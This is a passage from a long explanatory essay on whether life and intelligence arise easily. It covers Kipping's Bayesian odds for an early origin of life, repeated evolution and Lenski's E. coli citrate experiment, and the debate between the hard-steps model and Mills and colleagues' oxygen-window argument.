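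*An Objective Bayesian Analysis* deals with the prior differently. Instead of estimating λ, it compares the extremes of very fast and very slow life, and it treats the speed at which intelligence evolves as unknown too. Kipping's 2025 paper applies the resulting formula to newer evidence. If t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest sign of life, then for the dates below:

odds of fast life against slow life ≥ T / (2t)

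| Earliest sign of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossil evidence | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

The last row uses an estimate, based on duplicated genes, of when the last common ancestor of all known life existed. Kipping calls the result strong evidence because it passes the conventional threshold of 10 to 1.

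The figure of 13 combines two opposing effects. Suppose intelligence is a hard step. If the origin of life is also a hard step, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 4.4 billion years before us, and the chance that it falls in the first 0.204 billion is about 1 in 21.6. If the origin of life is a fast step, an early start is practically certain, which favours a fast origin by 21.6 to 1. But two hard steps take longer on average than one, so our late arrival is 1.66 times more likely if the origin of life is slow. Dividing 21.6 by 1.66 gives 13. The odds are a minimum because any faster rate for intelligence would increase them.

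Kipping tests this result under several different assumptions. With 1.8 billion habitable years left instead of 0.9 billion, the odds rise to 15 to 1, and no value for the remaining time brings them below 11 to 1. Even if an unknown civilization had already existed in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago, the odds would still be about 10 to 1. If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, the odds could fall to 9 to 1. Kipping cautions that the estimated date of the last common ancestor is a recent result that may not hold up, and that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

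Two assumptions in the model matter more than these changes. One is that a single random step leads from life to intelligence. If four hard steps follow the origin of life, as the estimate of five in total suggests, life must have started early on most planets where intelligence evolves in time. The same calculation then gives odds of only about 5.6 to 1 for fast life. The other assumption is that life could have begun at any time in Earth's habitable history. If it needed conditions that lasted only the first half billion years, it had to start early or not at all, and Spiegel and Turner's ratio b/a is only about 2.5. Either way, the early start still favours easy life, but by less than Kipping's minimum.

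### Three factors in one likelihood

Other researchers had used different formulas for the same evidence, and Brewer and colleagues show that these formulas are compatible. They treat life and observers as one step and use Full Indexical Conditioning, their rule that adds a selection step to Neal's. The likelihood then has three factors, where N is the number of habitable planets, t₀ is the present age of the planet and t is the time at which life began:

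| What we learn | Factor |
|---|---|
| Someone exists | 1 − e^(−NλT) |
| Life here began before the present | (1 − e^(−λt₀)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) |
| Life here began at time t | λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt₀)) |

A 2008 paper by Brewer used only the last factor, because it treated our existence and the present date as background. A simplified version of Kipping's 2020 likelihood uses the last two. If we multiply all three factors, we count each piece of information once, and the term for the present age cancels.

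Suppose there are a million planets, each habitable for 10 billion years, and observers live on a planet that is 4.5 billion years old, where life began after 0.5 billion years.

| Expected wait for life | Someone exists | Began before the present | Began at 0.5 billion years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 billion years | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
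| 10^18 years | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

The early start favours the shortest wait over one of 1,000 billion years by about 7 to 1. Longer waits fit no worse until they are so long that probably none of the million planets would have life. This is the same floor near 1/N, so the date life began does little to exclude a very rare origin in a large universe. The derivation assumes that the number of observers on a planet doesn't depend on when life began there. If planets with an early start have more observers, an early date is less surprising and is weaker evidence about λ.

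For life, the evidence favours a quick origin under early-Earth conditions, by a factor of between 1.1 and about 15 depending on the assumptions. A factor near the top of that range would turn even odds into a fairly confident belief, but someone who began at a thousand to one against a quick origin should still think it unlikely. For intelligence, the dates are evidence against a quick origin. Carter's 2007 paper distinguishes the view that intelligence arises wherever conditions allow from the view that primitive life does so but intelligence still needs hard steps. Earth's history fits the second view better, unless evolving intelligence takes a long but predictable time. That history doesn't show whether intelligence arises on one in three planets with life or one in a trillion.

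## Does evolution repeat itself?

Every step that led to human intelligence happened in our own ancestry, so we would find it there however unlikely it was. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that could have been missing even though observers exist. Echolocation qualifies because we didn't need it to evolve. That is why, in the earlier example, finding it in bats favoured the hypothesis that echolocation is common over the hypothesis that it is rare by 100 to 1. A second origin of a trait that we did need also qualifies. Our existence guarantees that large brains evolved among our ancestors, but not that they evolved again in a lineage that split from ours when brains were still tiny.

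A simple model shows how much a second origin can reveal. Suppose observers need a certain trait, which arises at random an average of μ times per planet. Observers live only on planets where it arose at least once. Among those planets, the share where it arose more than once is:

P(two or more, given at least one) = 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

The share is 84 percent if μ is 3 and 0.05 percent if μ is one in a thousand. A second origin therefore favours the higher value by about 1,700 to 1, even for someone who accepts SSA and so learns almost nothing about μ from the first. The model assumes that the origins are independent, and much of the dispute about repeated evolution is over whether they are.

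### Gould's tape

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from some point in the distant past. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould described two different experiments, one that starts from identical conditions and one that changes a small detail at the outset. He also used "contingency" to mean both chance and dependence on earlier events. Philosophers have since combined these meanings, calling an outcome contingent if it depends on a history that did not have to happen.

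Simon Conway Morris draws the opposite lesson from convergent evolution, the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight. Sabre-toothed hunters evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and again among South American marsupials. Conway Morris concludes that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved motors that turn their flagella. These motors are close to the freely turning wheel that Carter thought no organism had evolved.

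A list of convergences has the same defect as Bostrom's telepathic survey, which collected replies only from planets where intelligence had evolved. Blount, Lenski and Losos note that biologists rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions and failed to evolve the trait. A list of one-offs would also be long, and would include elephants, chameleons, the platypus and humans. New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats, produced kiwis, flightless parrots and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground, rather than close copies of the land mammals found elsewhere.

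Whether evolution has repeated itself also depends on how closely two results must match. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood. Woodpeckers use a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chiselling teeth and a long finger. This counts as repetition if the results need only share a function, but not if they must also share an anatomy.

### What would count as intelligence again?

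The debate over intelligence has the same ambiguity. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, traces the sceptical side to the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson, who argued in 1964 that humans were a quirk of Earth's history and that we should not expect humanoids elsewhere. No extinct species has ever evolved again. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to this kind of argument that the search for extraterrestrials does not require humanoids, only creatures that can build and operate radio telescopes. There could be many routes to such creatures, even if each one is unlikely.

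| Author | What counts as the same outcome | Should we expect it to recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Gould | Anything like *Homo sapiens* | No |
| Simpson | Humanoids | No |
| Conway Morris | Beings that function much as humans do | Yes |
| Sagan | Any builder of radio telescopes | Yes, on some worlds |
| Lineweaver | Any builder of radio telescopes | No |

Gould and Sagan could both be right, because a replay of evolution might produce an intelligent species that doesn't look human. Sagan and Lineweaver disagree about whether human-like intelligence would evolve again at all, so they can't both be right.

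Sagan thought that it is generally better to be smart than stupid, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants have done very well without it. Of more than 28 major groups of animals, he thought that only the one that includes vertebrates had evolved intelligence, and perhaps also the cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Sagan objected that microbes did evolve intelligence, because they are our ancestors. Lineweaver sides with Mayr, who was referring to the lineages that separated from ours. Bacteria outside our ancestry have evolved for about 3 billion years without becoming intelligent.

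Lineweaver also thinks the fossil trend is an illusion produced by looking backwards from ourselves. Researchers measure the trend with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain weight with its body size. Humans have a very high quotient, so it is bound to rise along the line that leads to us, just as relative nose length rises along the line that leads to elephants. Most of the lineages that split from ours kept roughly the same relative brain size.

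That rules out the human line as evidence of a general trend. But the quotient also rose in birds, in dolphins, and in the group containing hoofed mammals and carnivores, all after they had separated from our ancestors. Those increases could be second origins, so Lineweaver needs a separate argument to dismiss them, which he bases on what these animals inherited from the ancestors they share with us.

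### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists now replay the tape on a small scale, which Gould thought nobody could do. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor and put each in its own flask of glucose solution. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples that they can later revive. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and has now returned to the university. The researchers restarted it at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli* (2025), a post on the experiment's website.

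The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. They begin growing almost as soon as they reach fresh solution, whereas the ancestor took about an hour. Useful mutations often occurred in the same genes in several populations, though rarely at the same point in the DNA.

The solution also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't consume when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some cells in one flask evolved the ability to feed on it. Citrate was far more plentiful than glucose, so the population grew several times larger. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, recall that Lenski at first thought all the populations were following a uniform path, and that this flask changed his mind. None of the other populations has evolved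 the ability in the 20 years since.

One explanation was a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time. Alternatively, the ability might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. To test this, Blount and his colleagues revived frozen samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was responsible, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve the ability.

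Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, report that replaying evolution from 270 samples produced 17 new citrate users. These came from 13 samples, all from generation 20,000 or later. The mutation was too rare to measure in the original ancestor, occurring fewer than four times per ten trillion cells per generation.

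The genomes revealed three stages, which Blount and colleagues call potentiation, actualization and refinement:

1. Earlier mutations created a genetic background in which citrate use was within reach. One branch of the population was especially well prepared, with 8 of its 37 samples producing citrate users in the replays, against 4 of 152 in two other branches. Blount and colleagues infer at least two preparatory mutations.
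2. A stretch of DNA was then duplicated, with the copy next to the original. This placed a gene for importing citrate, which is normally silent in oxygen, beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The new ability was almost useless at first. A strain engineered to have only this change took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after its glucose ran out, but in the experiment the next transfer came every 24 hours.
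3. Further mutations, including extra copies of the new arrangement, made citrate a practical food.

Competition mattered as well as mutation. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigates why the ability to use citrate took so long to appear. The ability would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor, but rivals were then improving so quickly on glucose that they would have outcompeted any citrate users. Adaptation to glucose later made the ability harmful. It became slightly beneficial again only after further mutations, and by then competition had eased enough for a weak citrate user to survive and improve.

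### What the flasks can say about intelligence

Unlike the history of life on Earth, this experiment lets us count the failures. If each flask had had a 90 percent chance of producing citrate users, the chance of at most one success in twelve would have been about one in nine billion. So citrate use was not inevitable in those conditions over that period. But even twelve replays leave its probability very uncertain, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 38 percent.

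Citrate users who could examine only their own flask couldn't make this calculation, and neither can we for intelligence.

The result also depends on the conditions. Blount, Lenski and Losos mention a later study that found more citrate-using mutants under prolonged, intense selection for that ability. The figure of one in twelve therefore applies to populations grown in glucose and transferred daily, not to *E. coli* in general. Any estimate for intelligence would likewise depend on what the environment selected for.

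We can't get a value of p from replays of this sort. The bacteria already had a working gene for importing citrate and needed only to use it in new circumstances. Nobody has replayed the hundreds of millions of years between the first nervous systems and humans. The experiment does undermine Sagan's inference that a useful trait is likely to evolve. Citrate use eventually proved a huge advantage, yet eleven populations have gone without it for more than 80,000 generations.

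Other experiments make evolution look more repeatable. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved them from glucose to maltose, another sugar. The twelve at first differed widely in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations most of that difference had disappeared. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found that populations often improve to a similar degree, even when the underlying genes differ.

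They also found that repetition becomes less common the longer populations have been apart. In nature, too, close relatives converge more often than distant ones. Life on another planet would presumably share no ancestors with us, so examples of convergence on Earth probably overstate how closely that life would resemble ours.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains and complex behaviour, as did several animals more closely related to us. The dates in the table are from Shulman and Bostrom, except the one for dolphins, which is from Lineweaver. The table uses 4 billion years as the age of life.

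| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Share of life's history spent apart | Evidence of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | 14% | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | 7.5% | Toolmaking, deceiving rivals to protect hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | 2.5% | Tool use, number sense, recognizing themselves in mirrors |
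| Dolphins | About 85 million years ago | 2% | Large brains for their body size |

Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Because our existence did not require clever crows, Shulman and Bostrom treat them as evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from the earliest nervous systems to complex learning, memory and tool use. This removes some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so it should lower anyone's overall probability that intelligence was hard to evolve.

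Lineweaver disputes how independent the cases are. Biologists often cite eyes as a trait that evolved many times, but the animals that evolved them all inherited the light-sensitive proteins their eyes use, called opsins, and some of the same genes for controlling eye development, such as PAX6. By Lineweaver's estimate, these animals have evolved separately for only about 12 percent of their history. He compares them to inventors in one workshop, using the same tools and materials. Dolphins and humans likewise inherited a head, a small brain and a common set of genes for modifying it.

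The percentage is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the difficult parts came before or after the split. Octopuses are good evidence about how brains evolve from a simple nervous system, since that happened after their ancestors and ours had separated. But they don't show how hard it was to evolve a nervous system in the first place, which Shulman and Bostrom say happened only once on Earth. Some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor could also have been essential to later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve.

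The chain-product rule from earlier makes the limits of this evidence explicit:

p = P(simple nervous systems arise) × P(clever animals follow) × P(technology follows)

Octopuses, crows and elephants provide evidence mainly about the middle term. Even if that evidence showed the term was close to 1, a first term of one in a thousand and a last term of one in a hundred would make p only about one in 100,000.

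### From clever animals to technology

Similar abilities may depend on very different brains. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are not easy to adapt to other tasks. If an octopus brain works in a way that evolution can't extend to human-level thought, its cleverness is weak evidence about the last term.

An animal's body and habitat may also prevent it from building technology. Lineweaver observes that the dolphin family evolved large brains between about 60 and 20 million years ago but has not built telescopes. An animal that lives under water and has no hands may be unable to build one, however intelligent it is. Octopuses have capable arms, but they also live under water.

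Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* argues that the main difference between humans and other apes is syntax, the rules for arranging words. Wild chimpanzees have about three dozen calls, each with its own meaning. English speakers use about the same number of basic sounds, which mean nothing alone but combine into an unlimited number of words and sentences. The article argues that the same ability to put things in order lets people plan far ahead. Chimpanzees fish for termites with twigs, but none collects twigs the evening before.

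Greater intelligence is not always an advantage, either. Chimpanzees in Uganda often reach a grove of fruit trees to find that monkeys with brains half the size have already stripped it. In this case, the monkeys' specialized way of life works better than the chimpanzees' versatile intelligence.

Mills and colleagues are less sure that human intelligence is exceptional. They accept that people innovate with tools far more than other animals do, but think that discoveries about animal minds weaken the case for calling our intelligence a hard step. Conway Morris seems to have moved the other way. In a later talk reported by Smithsonian Magazine, he argued that animals fall far short of human reasoning and would never reach it. The magazine found this hard to reconcile with parts of *Life's Solution*.

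Only one species has built a technological civilization, but this doesn't settle whether intelligence is inevitable. Lineweaver argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved independently on several continents. He also asks who occupied the supposed niche for intelligence 500 million years ago. But the first species to fill that niche would necessarily find that it had no earlier occupant. Shulman and Bostrom add that humans now dominate the planet and have wiped out their closest relatives, so a technological species may normally prevent others from evolving.

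We can infer little about how readily technological species evolve from the fact that we are the only one on Earth. As a rough calculation, suppose that once clever animals exist, a technological species arises on average every 50 million years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the chance that a second species would have made the same transition since then is about 1 in 5,000. If the average wait were 50 billion years, the chance would be about 1 in 5 million. We should expect to be alone in either case, so being alone barely favours one rate over the other. Mills and colleagues give further reasons why an event that happened only once need not have been improbable.

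The time that passed before we arrived is better evidence, but how strong it is depends on when we start counting. *Children of time* (Mussini 2023) questions the assumption that human-like intelligence is a one-off event, and emphasizes how recent intelligence is on a geological timescale. If the dolphin lineage alone would take 50 million years on average to develop technology, there would be a 67 percent chance of seeing none from it in 20 million years. Dolphins are therefore evidence that large brains don't quickly lead to technology, though large brains may still usually lead to it eventually.

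Inference's *A Lonely Universe* makes a more general case for pessimism. All known life shares an origin, many organisms share complex cells, and far fewer share intelligence. The more recent a transition is in a lineage, the more specific and uncommon it tends to be, partly because a recent innovation has had less time to spread to descendants. Lineweaver goes further and argues that if no close relative on Earth shares our kind of intelligence, distant aliens are even less likely to. That may hold for any one alien species, but it doesn't follow for the whole universe, where intelligence could have billions of separate chances to evolve.

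### Two proposed bottlenecks

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two transitions were much harder than the rest: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Each required a code and an interpreter, and the code and interpreter were not much use without each other. The genetic code, for example, matches short sequences of DNA or RNA to the building blocks of proteins. Cells read it using molecules that their own genes specify.

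Prokopenko and colleagues call such a transition an algorithmic bottleneck if it meets three conditions. Symbols must stand for functions, some machinery must carry out what the symbols specify, and the code must help to build or maintain that machinery. In their notation, a code C determines an interpreter I = f(C), and the organism that results preserves the code, so that C = g(I). A stable system therefore needs a code that reproduces itself through its own interpreter:

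C* = g(f(C*))

In their view, language meets the conditions because shared symbols shape the behaviour of the people who interpret and pass them on. Animal calls do not, because they mostly concern the caller's immediate situation. Multicellular life could have been difficult to evolve and still not have been a bottleneck in this sense.

To explain why the transitions might be hard, Prokopenko and colleagues model molecules or speakers as players in a game who gain from using the same code. Many different codes are possible, so players may settle on incompatible ones. Errors and free riders can also disrupt a code before it becomes established. The researchers suggest that the path to a shared code may pass through a saddle point, which draws a population in from some directions and pushes it away in others. Only populations on a narrow course would get through, while the rest could settle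 into stable but stagnant ways of life.

They present this as a conjecture, and it does not give a probability for either transition. Even a narrow evolutionary path can be easy to find given enough populations and time. Each transition is known to have happened only once, but that does not settle the matter either, because both are in our own ancestry.

All known life uses essentially the same genetic code, so the code must be at least as old as the last common ancestor. If Kipping's date for that ancestor is right, the code arose within about 200 million years of the first oceans. That early date favours a quick origin of life by up to about 13 to 1, and it is equally strong evidence against the code having been a hard step, unless the code could arise only under conditions that soon disappeared.

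Language is a better candidate for a hard step. It appeared late, and Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, which could be language. If language was a hard step, fewer than 63 percent of planets that produce clever apes would develop it in time, however often evolution produces animals like crows and octopuses.

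## Environmental windows: the case that intelligence was likely once conditions allowed it

Mills and colleagues make the most developed scientific case that intelligence was likely once conditions allowed it. Language and the other proposed hard steps look improbable because each seems to have happened only once, and late. Mills and colleagues argue that likely events could show the same pattern, because later history may have erased or prevented other examples, and the events may have had to wait until conditions on the planet allowed them.

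They compare eight published lists of hard steps and take the five most popular candidates:

1. The origin of life
2. Oxygenic photosynthesis, in which cells use sunlight to split water and release oxygen
3. Eukaryotic cells, the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi
4. Multicellular animals
5. *Homo sapiens*

At first sight, these candidates fit the hard-steps model well. Each seems to have happened once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years.

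Carter's case for hard steps relied on the premise that evolution and the Sun run on unrelated timescales, and he saw no obvious reason for a long delay before humans appeared. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can easily think of reasons. Carter treated Earth as equally fit for humans throughout its history, but its surface has changed radically and irreversibly, mainly because of life.

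### Events that only look unique

We can use the earlier model of repeated origins to calculate how strongly a single origin suggests that a step is rare. If a step happens at random an average of three times per planet, only 16 percent of the planets where it happens at all have exactly one origin. If it happens on average once per thousand planets, nearly all such planets do. Finding a single origin therefore favours the rare step by about 6 to 1. If the alternative is an average of ten origins per planet, the ratio is about 2,200 to 1. These figures assume that we would know about every origin and that one origin doesn't affect the chance of another.

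An innovation can seem unique because evidence of its other origins has disappeared. Mills and colleagues draw on work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found in 2006 that seemingly unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old. Their greater age leaves more time for other examples to vanish. Vermeij also looked at groups that had each evolved the same innovation fairly recently. Between half and three-quarters of those with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and such small groups can easily die out.

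The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how this could happen. Plants and algae capture light with plastids, structures descended from cyanobacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* has its own light-capturing structures, which its ancestors acquired from a different line of cyanobacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Some biologists count these as new plastids, although the origin of plastids had been widely regarded as a unique event. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out over 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognize their fossils as evidence of a second origin. Some puzzling early fossils that look like eukaryotes could likewise come from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea that left no descendants.

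Organisms that succeed with a new ability can also stop others from evolving it later. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, once using retinal and once using chlorophyll. Modelling by Burnetti and Ratcliff suggests that one system gets more from each unit of light and the other more from each unit of protein. Neither can displace the other, but each can crowd out newcomers that work the same way, which may be why there are only two systems.

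An innovation can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise, which the astrobiologists Schulze-Makuch and Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life began when the air had no oxygen, and probably could not have begun if oxygen had been present. Photosynthetic organisms later added oxygen to the atmosphere, so life could no longer start in the same way.

These examples are evidence that the mechanisms are real, but plastids and light-harvesting in general are not among the five candidates. Multicellularity is the clearest case of repetition on the list. At least four eukaryotic lineages besides animals have evolved complex bodies, including land plants and mushroom-forming fungi. Animals are unusual because their cells can swallow other cells, so whether the step was unique depends on how narrowly we define it. The suggestion about humans is more speculative. An industrial civilization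 hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no traces we could recognize.

If the first arrival always blocks a second, every planet where the step happens has exactly one origin, however easy or hard the step was. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a single origin isn't evidence for either a hard step or an easy one. *Paulinella* is better evidence for an easy step because it is an actual second origin, although it came about 900 million years or more after the first.

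### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues explain humans' late arrival mainly by the history of oxygen, which makes up about 21 percent of the air today. Earth's early atmosphere had almost none. Oxygen became a permanent part of it between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, during the Great Oxidation Event. Most estimates put the minimum level after that at 1 to 10 percent of today's, though it may have been lower. Oxygen settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

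| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When Earth reliably had enough | Share of Earth's history before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago | 52% |
| Multicellular animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but after the Great Oxidation began | At least 52% |
| Long-term human life | 53–59% | About 400 million years ago | 91% |
| Open-air fire | About 88% | About 400 million years ago | 91% |

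The oxygen range for human life is based on levels at the highest permanent settlements. Fire matters because an industrial civilization like ours depends on burning fuel. By these figures, Earth has been fit for people for only the last 9 percent of its history, so our late arrival is not surprising.

The case is weaker for animals. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. An experiment with yeast that grows in clusters offers a possible explanation for the delay. The clusters grew much larger with no oxygen and at 72 percent of today's level, but at 27 percent they stayed closer to their original size. Low oxygen might have kept bodies small even after there was enough to support life. But the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had beating flagella, which yeast lacks. Early animals could have used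 them to stir the water and draw in more oxygen.

Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two candidates, because both happened before it built up. Life couldn't begin until oceans had formed and perhaps until sterilizing meteorite impacts had stopped. Its earliest possible traces date from 200 to 800 million years after that.

Mills and colleagues consider whether sea temperature delayed oxygenic photosynthesis. Some evidence from ancient rocks and reconstructed proteins suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, and modern cyanobacteria stop growing at about 70 to 73°C, so the timing could have depended on when the seas cooled. But many climate modellers estimate that those seas were only 0 to 40°C. If so, something else must have caused the delay, such as a shortage of land and fresh water. The environmental explanation is therefore least certain for oxygenic photosynthesis,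 which produced the oxygen that every later step depended on.

### A delay is not a probability

A suitable environment removes a barrier to an innovation but doesn't produce the innovation. Mills and colleagues themselves say that such environments explain when innovations happened, not how.

We can see how much their argument changes the result by restarting the clock when oxygen reached modern levels. Suppose everything from then until the rise of technology amounts to one random step, equally likely to happen in any year. In the earlier calculation, we arrived 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of 5.3 billion. If only the oxygen-rich part counts, we arrived 0.4 billion years into a window of 1.3 billion. The table shows how well different values of p fit each date, compared with a tiny p. In the last column, p is the chance of intelligence on a planet that has already reached modern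 oxygen levels.

| Chance of intelligence (p) | Fit, counting all habitable time | Fit, counting only oxygen-rich time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Our arrival date favours a tiny p over 0.99 by 10 to 1 if we count all habitable time, but favours 0.99 by 1.13 to 1 if we count only oxygen-rich time. The oxygen argument therefore removes most of the timing evidence against local inevitability, provided that "suitable planet" means one with plenty of oxygen. But it provides almost no evidence for local inevitability, so someone who thinks that intelligence arises on one oxygen-rich planet in a million has no reason to change their mind.

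Environmental windows also make single origins harder to explain. When an environmental barrier lifts, biologists generally expect several lineages to evolve the same innovation at about the same time. Complex multicellularity fits that pattern, but all living eukaryotes descend from one group, and oxygenic photosynthesis survives only in one group and in cells that took in its members. For the model to explain these two steps, either other lineages must have evolved them and left no known evidence, or the first lineage to do so must have kept others from following.

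The dates for eukaryotes are becoming more favourable to the model. The oldest eukaryotic fossils that Mills and colleagues accept are about 1.65 billion years old, more than half a billion years younger than the Great Oxidation. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes newly reported Australian microfossils that resemble eukaryotes, some of them hundreds of millions of years older than previous finds. If these are eukaryotes, the group appeared much sooner after oxygen became available.

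Daniel Mills, the lead author, said that hard steps "may not actually exist", according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the paper, Mills and colleagues do not call *Homo sapiens* inevitable, and they say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

### Moving the luck to the planet

Even if evolution needed no luck once oxygen was available, a planet might need luck to become rich in oxygen. For a young rocky planet with liquid water, the chain-product rule gives:

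p = P(right starting conditions) × P(oxygen builds up in time) × P(intelligence follows)

Mills and colleagues accept that a planet's make-up or orbit could keep oxygen from building up in time. They add that oxygen could rise faster on other planets than it did on Earth, and that it is unclear whether Earth's pace was typical.

Carter's argument therefore also applies to oxygen. Earth took about 4.2 billion of its roughly 5.6 billion habitable years to become reliably fit for humans. If suitable planets usually take far less time, our late arrival is still surprising. If they usually take far more, most become uninhabitable first, and Earth was lucky. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow, which would explain the coincidence but make Earth unusual. They also acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

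They think the first rise of oxygen was probably not unlikely. Once photosynthesis was releasing oxygen, it might have taken about 100,000 years to overwhelm the gases that consumed it, or hundreds of millions of years while the planet's interior cooled. In some models, even the later rise to modern levels requires only enough time.

A model by Horne and colleagues, which Donoghue and colleagues summarize, makes the outcome less certain. Oxygen production depends on phosphorus, which reaches the sea when rocks on land weather. Photosynthetic organisms trap phosphorus in sediments, and weathering can't release it until the air contains oxygen. In the model, the Great Oxidation soon follows if photosynthesis evolves late, because plenty of phosphorus has already built up. If photosynthesis evolves early, the oxidation takes longer, and in some runs it never happens. Early photosynthesis could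 therefore prevent intelligence from evolving, even though it would seem to leave more time for it.

### Hard steps with delays

The most direct published response comes from Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Watson accepts that environmental change held evolution back but keeps the hard steps. After some of the steps, the next one can't happen until the planet has changed. If these delays add up to Δ, there are n hard steps and the habitable lifetime is T, then:

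expected date of the last step = (n × T + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson puts T at about 5.7 billion years, with humans arriving 80 percent of the way through. With no delays, the best fit is four hard steps. Watson then allows for a delay of about half a billion years between the origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, and about a billion more while eukaryotes diversified and helped transform the planet. These delays bring Δ to 1.5 billion years and lower the best fit to between two and three steps.

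If the environment instead ruled out humans for 4.2 billion years, as the oxygen figures suggest, the same formula gives about 0.3, and no hard step is needed. In Watson's version, a delay begins only after a hard step has happened, so oxygenic photosynthesis took a long time to appear because it depended on a lucky innovation. Mills and colleagues think that unsuitable conditions may have held evolution back instead.

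Watson considers oxygenic photosynthesis a good candidate because it requires two light-capturing systems and a unique catalyst for splitting water. Only cyanobacteria evolved it, and algae and plants acquired it from them. The other main candidate is the origin of eukaryotes, though Watson allows that it might have been nearly inevitable once oxygen was available. The case for both relies partly on each appearing to have evolved only once, and it is weaker because other origins may have left no trace or the first may have blocked later ones.

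Watson also counts the human combination of abilities as unlikely, because nothing fundamental seems to have prevented a technological species from arising at any time in the last 500 million years. But a wait of 500 million years is weak evidence that such a species is unlikely to evolve. If the average wait on an oxygen-rich planet were 565 million years, we would not be unusually late, and 90 percent of such planets would produce a technological species within a window of 1.3 billion years.

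Other work from 2026 challenges parts of the case. Prokopenko and colleagues object that the five-step list leaves out the genetic code and symbolic language, which they propose as the two bottlenecks. This is partly a difference in labels, since Mills and colleagues group the code with the origin of life. But oxygen can't explain the timing of either, because the code arose before there was any in the air and language arose some 400 million years after there was enough. Endres (2026), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, uses information theory to argue that the first cell faced formidable barriers in the time available on the early Earth. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) still relies on hard-step reasoning, treating life's early appearance as a selection effect that can't be used to judge how easily life starts.

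### What telescopes could settle

The rival models make different predictions about biosignatures, signs of life such as gases in a planet's atmosphere. Our existence doesn't depend on what other planets' atmospheres contain, so a survey of them would avoid the selection effect that limits evidence from our own history.

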